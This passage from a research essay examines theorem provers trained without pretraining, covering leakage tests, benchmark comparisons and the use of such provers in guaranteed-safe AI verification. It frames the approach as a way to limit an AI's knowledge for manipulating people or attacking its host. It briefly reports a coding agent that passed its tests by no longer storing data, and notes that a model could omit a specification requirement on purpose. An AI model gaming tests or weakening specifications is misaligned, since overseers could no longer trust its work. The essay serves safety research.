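One method is to train a small, simple network, called a probe, to predict something the builder removed, using the prover's internal activity as input. For example, the probe might predict whether a renamed theorem came from a file about probability, or what a symbol's original name was. Olšák and colleagues ran a very similar name-guessing experiment, although they wanted to show how well their network captured the meaning of formulas.

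A high probe score is weak evidence that a prover has learned information about people or the world, because the probe may be detecting only mathematical knowledge. For example, any prover that can work with probability can recognize a theorem about it. The tester therefore needs a second prover of similar strength, trained only on generated statements. If the probe scores much higher on the prover trained on human-written statements, the difference is a sign that those statements leaked such information.

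Another test measures how quickly the prover learns ordinary text. If its weights already contain some knowledge of English or of people, it should need less training than a network without that knowledge. Random weights are the wrong comparison here too, because Cowsik and colleagues' network contained no factual knowledge and still learned real data faster than a random one. A tester who used random weights could therefore mistake the prover's general skill for leakage.

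A builder can also test the cleaning by planting a marker. Before deleting the comments and renaming the symbols, the builder inserts an invented word or an arbitrary number in many of the places that the cleaning should cover. If a probe can later recover the marker from the trained prover, the cleaning failed somewhere. This test checks only the channels where the builder planted a marker, but its result is clear and it takes little work.

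Any of these tests needs careful scoring, because shortcuts can raise the score. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their four-option biology test, where chance is 25%. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and had their own models judge each answer separately. A probe can find similar shortcuts. For example, if the test's theorems about probability are longer than the others, the probe could score well just by measuring length.

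## Measuring how far provers without pretraining have got

TacticZero proved 132 of its 268 test theorems, and rlCoP proved 1,624 of 3,252. Both scores are close to 50%, but they don't show which prover is stronger, because the theorems came from different libraries and the provers could make different moves. Most of the scores in earlier sections are hard to compare for the same reasons.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

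A fair comparison gives both provers the same formal statements, library, tactics and amount of search. It also lists the human inputs each received.

The amount of search can greatly change a prover's score. If a prover has probability p of proving a statement in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of proving it at least once in k attempts. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 72% chance over 128 attempts.

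Attempts also differ in how much computation they use, so the number of attempts alone doesn't measure a prover's budget. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of formal statements, is a good example of reporting both. It tests a version of AlphaProof with 1,000 simulations per attempt (about 0.05 hours on one TPU, Google's AI chip) and with 16,000 (about 0.8 hours), and reports the mean and spread over ten attempts per problem. The test leaves out AlphaProof's training on variants of each problem. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), that training often finds strategies that the general model could not find in days of searching, so it does more than extend the search.

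Testers can measure how much of a score comes from the tactics by running them without the network. The automated tactic metis_tac alone proved only 13 of TacticZero's 268 test theorems, while AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone solved 14 of 30 problems, more than half of the full system's 25.

A pretrained prover's training text may also have included the solutions. The problems in miniF2F have been public for years, and Kripner and Straka point out that the training text of several provers is undisclosed, so outsiders can't check it for test problems. The safest remedy is to test on problems written after the model's training ended. A prover that started from random weights can't have learned solutions from pretraining, but it may have practised on the test statements.

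### What Reap's prover solves

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents Reaper-1, a "lightweight" prover with 1.7 billion parameters that runs on the paper's open search software, Reap. Reaper-1 is not a prover without pretraining, because it started from the general language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It was trained next on Lean code and mathematical text, and then on steps from existing Lean proofs. After that, it learned from its own searches on about 25,000 competition problems. A separate pretrained model with 8 billion parameters picks theorems from Mathlib for it to use.

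With 32 attempts per problem, Reaper-1 solved 195 of miniF2F's 244 test problems, or 79.9%. On PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it solved 21 of 660, or 3%. Learning from its own searches helped considerably on miniF2F, where Reaper-1 had scored 62.3% before that stage.

The method of searching the library also affected how many problems Reaper-1 solved. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model that picks theorems with two older rule-based methods, Reaper-1 solved 185 problems with one and 165 with the other, using the same prover weights. A test that lets each prover use its own search method therefore partly measures that method.

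Reaper-1's proofs also show that step counts can understate the work tactics do. On problems it could solve both before and after practising, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2. But a typical step grew from 19 characters to 66, and Lean took 43 milliseconds to run it instead of 12. Multiplying steps by time gives about 260 milliseconds per proof before practice and 225 after. This estimate is rough because the times include steps that the search tried and abandoned, but it suggests that Lean does nearly as much work as before. Training rewarded proofs with few steps, so the network learned to do more in each one. Wang and colleagues suggest that future training should also count the time a step takes.

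They removed training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test problem. This filter couldn't remove anything Qwen3 had already learned.

### The systems so far

The tests in this table differ, so the percentages don't rank the systems.

| System | Subject or environment | Human inputs in training | Hardest or best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ota and colleagues | Propositional logic | None | 9 of 30 textbook theorems |
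| Minimo | Logic, arithmetic, group theory | None | Nine-step proofs in group theory |
| Purgał and Kaliszyk's game | Several logics | None | 79 human-written problems in first-order logic |
| rlCoP | Mizar's library | Statements, library | 1,624 of 3,252 test problems |
| HOL Light prover | HOL Light | Statements, library, tactics | 56.3% of 3,225 validation theorems |
| TacticZero | HOL4 | Statements, library, tactics; slight pretraining on library statements | 132 of 268 test theorems |
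| AlphaGeometry | Plane geometry | Library, deduction engine | 25 of 30 olympiad problems, one with a faulty proof |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Plane geometry | The same, plus pretrained weights in some networks | 42 of 50 olympiad problems; 38 probably without pretraining |
| HyperTree Proof Search | Metamath | All except tactics | 72.4% of 1,000 test theorems |
| NanoProof | Lean | All five | 50.8% of miniF2F |
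| STP | Lean | All five | 65.0% of miniF2F |
| SGS | Lean | All five, with proofs only through its starting model | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% on its practice problems |
| AlphaProof | Lean | All five | Three problems at the 2024 olympiad, including the hardest |

Only geometry systems have reached olympiad level without using human proofs or pretrained weights. In other areas of mathematics, the best results are proofs of textbook exercises and of theorems from existing libraries, many of them routine.

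The amount of pretraining varies widely among the five. NanoProof's pretraining used 10 billion tokens. AlphaProof's used 300 billion, followed by training on 300,000 proof steps, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). Kripner and Straka describe NanoProof as trained from scratch because they did all of its training themselves, but that training included a great deal of human mathematics.

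### What pretrained systems prove in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal statement was already in Mathlib and had been vetted by experts. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. These checks answer all four of Xena's questions about a Lean proof.

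Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the independent checker nanoda accepted all of the nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems the proof relies on.

No prover without pretraining has done anything close to this. But the proof can't be treated as a test score, because Alpöge guided the approach and nobody has published a computing budget for another system to match. The proof also draws on published research. The code builds directly only on Mathlib, so it has to prove every other result it uses. Claude could have learned of these results from its training text, whereas a prover that had never read any mathematics would have to discover them.

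Length is also a poor measure of the achievement. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that six checkers accepted. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

*LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) provides results that are easier to compare. Its system, also called LEAP, uses the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro without extra training in Lean. LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly, revising its attempt using Lean's error messages. If this fails, the model plans a proof in English and writes a Lean sketch that proves the theorem from new lemmas. Lean checks the sketch, and a language model judges whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. LEAP then works on the lemmas in the same way and keeps each proved lemma for use anywhere in the proof.

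LEAP proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in two runs, while Gemini alone proved none in 128 attempts per problem. The median human score was 2 points out of 120. Two other systems built on pretrained models had also solved all 12.

The second test was Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that experts translated into Lean by hand. Kung and colleagues describe a rise from under 10% to 70%. The lower figure fits Gemini's average over single attempts, about 2.4%, but Gemini solved about 12% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts.

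| System | Lean-IMO-Bench problems solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 attempts | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Numina-Lean-Agent, another system | 20 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 34 |
| LEAP | 42 |

The systems in all four rows use the same model, so the differences come from how they apply it and how much computation they use. Memorized solutions probably explain little of Gemini's ability to write Lean directly, because giving it a correct proof in English didn't increase the number of problems it solved in 128 attempts. Memorized solutions could still have helped LEAP with its plans.

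Geometry was the exception, with LEAP solving only two of the 14 problems. It is also the one subject where networks trained from random weights do well. But Lean lacks a specialized geometry engine like AlphaGeometry's, so even here the comparison is partly between tools.

### How much of the gap is spending

Training budgets differ by a factor of more than 10,000. The next table combines reported figures, some from Kripner and Straka's comparison, with simple conversions. An A100 is an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). Different chips are only roughly comparable.

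| System | Computation for training |
|---|---|
| TacticZero | 14 GPU-days |
| HOL Light prover | Over 25 years on ordinary processors |
| AlphaGeometry | About 820 years on ordinary processors, just to generate problems |
| NanoProof | About 15 GPU-days of learning from its own proofs |
| Reaper-1 | 60 A100-days of learning from its own proofs |
| ABEL, a successor to HyperTree Proof Search | 96 A100-days |
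| HyperTree Proof Search | 1,260 A100-days |
| AlphaProof | 80,000 TPU-days of reinforcement learning, plus 100,000 to translate problems |

The figures for provers built on an existing model leave out most of the computation. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining the model behind one rival took about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousand times as many as their whole project used.

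Ota and colleagues' system is at the other extreme, with a network of about a million parameters. Each of its six generations involved at most about 1.4 million moves (25 × 8,192 × 7). By a rough calculation, the whole run took no more than 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which an A100 could do in about an hour. The pretrained model that Kripner and Straka mention took about three million times as much computation to train, before any specialization in proofs.

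These large differences in computation may not explain the whole gap, because computation predicts strength poorly even among similar provers. HyperTree Proof Search and ABEL both solved about 41% of miniF2F, though ABEL used a thirteenth of the computation and did its reinforcement learning on only 244 statements. NanoProof scored higher than either with much less computation. The tests used different versions of Lean and different numbers of attempts, but these are unlikely to account for differences of that size, so better methods and data can evidently replace a lot of computation.

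Some provers without pretraining also stopped improving early. rlCoP gained nothing from five extra rounds of training, and performance in Purgał and Kaliszyk's game levelled off after a few rounds in most of its logics. Running the same programs for longer might achieve little, so part of the gap may come from their design.

Part of LEAP's strength doesn't depend on natural language. Sharing lemmas across a proof raised its score from 34 problems to 42, and a prover trained without English text could share lemmas in the same way. But that prover couldn't plan in English, and it would need another way to judge whether a lemma was worth trying.

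But nobody seems to have tried a better design at AlphaZero's scale outside geometry. AlphaZero needed about 830 processor-days of self-play to overtake Stockfish, 60 times TacticZero's total. In geometry, where Google DeepMind used a lot of compute, a network that started from random weights ended up performing as well as a pretrained one of the same size.

### What a fair test would look like

The geometry experiment is a good model because both networks trained on the same problems. A similar test in general mathematics could train three versions of one network on the same statements, with the same library and tactics:

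1. One starts from random weights.
2. One first trains on mathematical text, and the cost counts towards its budget.
3. One starts from an existing pretrained model, at no charge.

Comparing the first two would show whether training on human mathematics is a better use of computation than extra self-play. The third would show what a builder gives up by not using an existing pretrained model.

All three versions would choose their steps from a list, because a network with random weights can't write valid Lean. This puts the pretrained versions at a disadvantage, since they could otherwise write steps that aren't on the list. The testers should also run the pretrained versions without the list and report those scores separately. A program that picks tactics at random would show how much the tactics achieve by themselves.

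Experts would write the test problems after training ended, in several subjects and at several levels of difficulty. They would also have to check the formal statements by hand. All versions would get the same processor time per problem, including the time Lean takes to run each step, so a prover would gain nothing by packing more work into a single step.

The testers could use budgets of 15, 150 and 1,500 GPU-days to see whether pretraining only gives a network a head start. The smallest is about what TacticZero and NanoProof used, and the largest is more than AlphaZero needed to overtake Stockfish, although AlphaZero used older chips. Training each version three times at each budget would take about 15,000 GPU-days. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $720,000, not counting salaries or the CPUs that run Lean. AlphaProof's 180,000 TPU-days would cost about $8.6 million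 at the same hourly price.

If the gap between the versions shrank steadily as compute increased, unequal compute would be a good explanation for why today's provers without pretraining are weak. If the version with random weights levelled off well below the others, more compute alone wouldn't help, and its builders would have to change the moves, the practice statements or the way it learns.

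## Using such a prover on programs and safety specifications

To be useful for safety, a prover has to prove theorems about software or machines, not just sets and numbers, and someone has to give it formal descriptions of them. Those descriptions can contain the kind of information that the prover's builder tried to keep out during training.

### The prover's place in a guaranteed-safe system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of schemes for attaching a mathematical guarantee to an AI system. Each scheme has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

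A prover without world knowledge should be used in the verifier. It couldn't write the world model, because axioms don't imply how quickly a car brakes or what a drug does to the liver. It couldn't write the safety specification either, because it has no information about what harms people.

The prover could still help to check both. Engineers often replace a detailed model with a simpler one, and the prover could check whether the simpler model allows for everything the detailed one can do, since that is a mathematical question. It could also look for specifications that are too weak, using a test similar to Hobson's proposal to discard theorems that hold for trivial programs. If the prover shows that a robot that never moves meets the specification, the specification may be missing a requirement that the robot do its job.

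Even a perfect proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute. The guarantee for a year, or 525,600 steps, is then only about 59%. We can raise this figure with a better model but not with a stronger prover.

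### Learning to find loop invariants

The closest experiment to a self-taught prover for software is a small one. Laurent and Platzer (2022), in *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies*, trained a network to prove facts about programs with loops, using no human problems or proofs. This program is adapted from one of their examples:

```
start with y = 0 and x = any whole number from 1 up
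while y < 1000:
    x = x + y
    y = y + 1
check that x ≥ y
```

Testing can't show that the check always succeeds, because there are infinitely many starting values of x. A proof uses a loop invariant, which is a statement with three properties:

1. It is true before the loop starts.
2. If it is true before a pass through the loop, it is still true afterwards.
3. Once the loop has ended, it implies the fact to be proved.

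The invariant needs more than x ≥ y. That condition is true at the start, but each pass changes x to x + y and y to y + 1, so it stays true only if x + y ≥ y + 1, which means x ≥ 1. The invariant therefore has to include x ≥ 1. Adding y ≥ 0 is enough to keep x ≥ 1 true, because x + y is then at least 1, and y ≥ 0 stays true because y only increases. The full invariant is x ≥ y, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.

Laurent and Platzer wrote this way of reasoning as a program that leaves some choices open. When a proof fails, a procedure for simple arithmetic suggests extra assumptions that would complete it, and the network, called the solver, chooses which one to try. Some suggestions are useless. For example, if the proof needs x + y ≥ 1 and the only known fact is x ≥ 0, the procedure may suggest y ≥ 1, or it may suggest x < 0, which contradicts that fact.

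The solver learns to choose by AlphaZero's method. A failure scores −1. A success scores 1, minus 0.2 for each suggestion used and 0.3 for each guess that didn't come from the procedure, with a minimum of 0. The three-part invariant above scores 0.4.

A second network, the teacher, produces the practice problems. Random programs would be as poor practice as random formulas, since a typical valid one might just loop until x = 10 and then check that x = 10. The teacher instead works backwards, much like AlphaGeometry's problem generator. It chooses an invariant, writes a loop that preserves it, and adds a starting condition and a final check that fit. It then leaves the invariant out of the finished program.

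A teacher rewarded only for producing valid problems would learn to avoid the interesting kinds, which are harder to get right. Each problem therefore starts with a random list of requirements, such as including an "if" inside the loop, and the teacher loses up to 0.5 points for each one it violates.

The teacher trained for 20 rounds and made 8,000 attempts at writing a problem in each round. The solver then trained for 20 rounds on a collection of 50,000 of these problems. Each network had only 1.6 million parameters, and the whole run took about 16 hours on one computer with a consumer graphics card.

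Laurent and Platzer tested the solver on Code2Inv, a set of 132 short C programs with one loop each. The solver had to take the option it ranked highest at every step, without searching or backtracking.

| How the program made its choices | Code2Inv problems solved without search |
|---|---|
| At random | 18.4% |
| With a solver trained on an untrained teacher's problems | 39.7% |
| With a solver trained on the trained teacher's problems | 61.5% |

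Better practice problems raised the score by about as much as training a solver did. But the hand-written method can solve all 132 problems in a few seconds with an ordinary tree search and no network, so the benchmark doesn't show that learning is necessary.

Laurent and Platzer ruled out search because finding an invariant is usually a small part of a bigger task, and running another search at every step of a larger search soon takes too much computation. For use within a bigger task, 61.5% is still low. If a proof needed ten invariants and the solver had an independent 61.5% chance of finding each, it would get all ten right at the first attempt less than 1% of the time.

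The experiment is also less like self-play than it first appears. The teacher had finished training before the solver started, so it couldn't adapt to what was difficult for the solver, and a tree search without learning could solve about 90% of the teacher's problems. As in AlphaGeometry, much of the human knowledge is in the hand-written parts, which describe how to reason about loops and what makes a loop interesting. They contain nothing about people except a few hints about how programmers write code.

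### What a sorting routine reveals

If someone built a much stronger prover of this kind and wanted to use it on real software, each statement would need its own leakage audit, and some would pass far more easily than others.

A sorting routine f is correct if, for every finite list L of whole numbers, each item in f(L) is no larger than the next and each number occurs as often in f(L) as in L. The second condition is easy to forget, but without it, a routine that always returned an empty list would count as correct.

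A prover could learn little from this statement except that somebody cares about ordered lists. The prover also needs the routine and the rules of the programming language, but these can be almost as abstract as the axioms of arithmetic.

Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a real program with an equally abstract specification. The program, lean-zip, compresses data, and its developers proved that decompressing the result always recovers the original:

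decompress(compress(d)) = d

This holds for all data d and every compression setting. It would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, so one can't learn from the statement how compression works, or even that the compressed version should be shorter. One can learn more from the code, because it implements a widely used format whose details people chose.

### What a parser reveals

A parser is a program that reads data in a particular format, such as an email or an image file. A typical memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it, and attackers can often exploit such errors. The theorem might be that, for every input up to a certain size, the parser reads and writes only inside its own memory.

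To prove this, the prover needs a model of a computer. If the theorem is about source code, the model can be quite abstract, with memory as a collection of numbered cells. If it is about compiled code, the model has to include the processor's instructions and the relevant behaviour of the operating system. The prover could learn from this more detailed model that real computers store data in bytes and that programs open files, and perhaps that a computer can have several users.

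Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, prefers to verify compiled code, partly because the proof then doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. A builder therefore gets a stronger guarantee by giving the prover more information about real computers. This is more worrying than including the number 365 in a theorem about birthdays, because a system would need this sort of information to attack the computer it was running on.

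World knowledge is also harder to remove from programs than from mathematical libraries. An email parser may look for the words "From" and "Subject" in its input, and renaming them would change what the program does. One solution is to have the prover work on a more general theorem, that the parser is safe for any words of those lengths. The theorem about the real parser follows as a special case, and the prover never receives the actual words. This won't work if safety depends on the particular words, but memory safety often shouldn't.

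### What a controller reveals

Suppose a heater keeps a tank of liquid warm. Every minute, the liquid's temperature T moves a tenth of the way towards the room's temperature R, and the heater adds 8 degrees if it is on. The controller turns the heater on whenever T is below 60. The next temperature is therefore

0.9T + 0.1R + 8 if T is below 60, and 0.9T + 0.1R otherwise.

The theorem is that if T starts between 50 and 70 and R stays between 10 and 30, then T always stays between 50 and 70. With the heater on, T is between 50 and 60, so the next temperature is between 54 and 65. With the heater off, T is between 60 and 70, so the next temperature is between 55 and 66. The safe range is therefore a loop invariant, like the ones in Laurent and Platzer's experiment.

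Without the names and units, the prover's input would describe only a number that drifts towards another number and occasionally has something added to it. The drift reflects a law of physics, but the same equation also describes the voltage in a simple circuit, so the equation alone doesn't identify the system. A builder can hide more by measuring temperature on a scale where 50 is 0 and 70 is 1. If x is the temperature on this scale, the next value is 0.9x plus something between 0.2 and 0.3 when the heater is on, or minus something between 0.1 and 0.2 when it is off. The theorem is just as strong, but it no longer contains the original temperatures. The 0.9 remains because it depends on how fast the tank loses heat.

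Most safety-critical controllers need much richer models. A model for an aircraft has to cover air, weight and engines, and one for an insulin pump has to cover part of human physiology. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers in robotics and similar fields routinely write safety specifications, but the task gets harder as a system's surroundings become more open-ended.

Where people are involved, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that lists what people might do, without predicting what they will do. The proof then has to cover every possibility. For a self-driving car, the model could let pedestrians move in any direction at up to 10 metres per second. This would give the prover one fact about people, their top speed, instead of a theory of their behaviour. But if the model allows too many possibilities, no car that moves at a useful speed will satisfy the specification.

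The worst leak of world knowledge comes from proving a theorem about an AI system trained on human data, because the statement has to include the system's weights. A language model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, hundreds of times the estimated compressed size of Mathlib, and much of what the weights encode is about people and the world. Another option in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a specification that uses a trained network to recognize, say, whether an object is a person, has the same problem. A builder can avoid the first leak by having the AI system produce an ordinary program or plan and using the prover to verify only that.

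### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Pretrained models already do this kind of work on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

Fuzz testing runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a project that turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

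The kernel of the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq) checked the proofs. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. The work took a few weeks and, according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), a billion lines of Rocq.

Some of this work could have been done by a prover with no idea what the libraries are for.

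| Part of the work | Does it require knowing the code's purpose? |
|---|---|
| Stating that a program never crashes | No, the statement is much the same for every program |
| Writing a test program that uses the library sensibly | Yes, but the tests already existed |
| Choosing which assertions to check | Often, but these came with the code too |
| Finding invariants and proving the theorem | Not in principle, though it may help |
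| Fixing bugs | Yes |

Knowing a program's purpose can make its invariants easier to guess. Someone who knows that a program handles images will expect it to reserve memory for width times height pixels. A prover without that knowledge would have to work out the relationship from the code's arithmetic. One way to measure the difference would be to have Claude repeat some of the proofs from compiled code alone, with all names and readable text removed.

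Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, but the theorem is little help in choosing a patch. A parser that rejects every input never crashes, so a patch that made the parser useless could still lead to a valid proof. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. A prover without world knowledge could report an input that causes a crash, but someone else would have to decide what the program should do with that input.

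Crashes are a favourable case for such a prover because nearly every program should avoid them. Logic bugs, the subject of Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), break the unwritten rules for how a particular program should behave and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop might run smoothly while showing customers each other's orders. Somebody who understood shops and privacy would have to write down the rule against this before anyone could prove that the program follows it.

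### Dividing the work

As a compromise, people or a general-purpose model could write the specification and the main lemmas, while a prover without world knowledge fills in the proofs. The prover's mistakes do no harm because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the AI try again. A false lemma only wastes time, since the prover has to prove each lemma before using it.

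The arrangement also lets people concentrate on the part they can read. The theorem about lean-zip fits on one line, whereas nobody could review a billion lines of Rocq. People can hardly supervise the long search for proofs, so it helps that the system doing it has the least information about how to manipulate them.

The specification remains the weak point. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. A general-purpose model could leave an important requirement out of the specification, by accident or on purpose, and the prover's proof would then be valid without showing that the program meets that requirement.

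When a proof attempt fails, the program may have a bug, the prover may need another lemma, or the search may have been too short. To find out which, people have to send the prover more lemmas and revised statements, all of which carry some information about the program and its users. Freezing the prover's weights stops this information from accumulating across projects.

The number of lemmas could be a bigger obstacle. If the prover could manage ten moves between lemmas, and each move corresponded to one line of Rocq, a billion-line proof would need about 100 million lemmas. Much of such a proof is probably repetitive, but even 1% of those lemmas would be a million, far more than people could write. A general-purpose model would have to write them, and it would then be doing most of the mathematical work.

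If the general-purpose model is that capable, it could also finish the proofs itself, and the checker would make them just as trustworthy. Handing the easy steps to another system wouldn't make the model any less dangerous, since it would keep the same abilities and knowledge. Dividing the work is therefore worthwhile mainly when the prover without world knowledge is better at mathematics than the general-purpose model. People could then get difficult proofs while using only a modest general-purpose model, or none. At present, general-purpose models are much better than such provers in almost every area of mathematics outside geometry.

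Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), might use such a prover. According to ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the programme aims to combine scientific world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents. Neither ARIA's description of the programme nor Dalrymple (2023), a document also called *Mathematics for Safe AI*, takes a position on pretraining. But Dalrymple credits the latest language models with making much of the recent work feasible, and expects AI to help write specifications, which would require world knowledge.

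ARIA also funds a benchmark project by Jason Gross of Theorem, who co-wrote Anthropic's account of the library proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues intend the guarantee to come from the world model and the verifier, so they are neutral about how developers train or contain the main AI system and have little need for a prover that knows nothing about the world.
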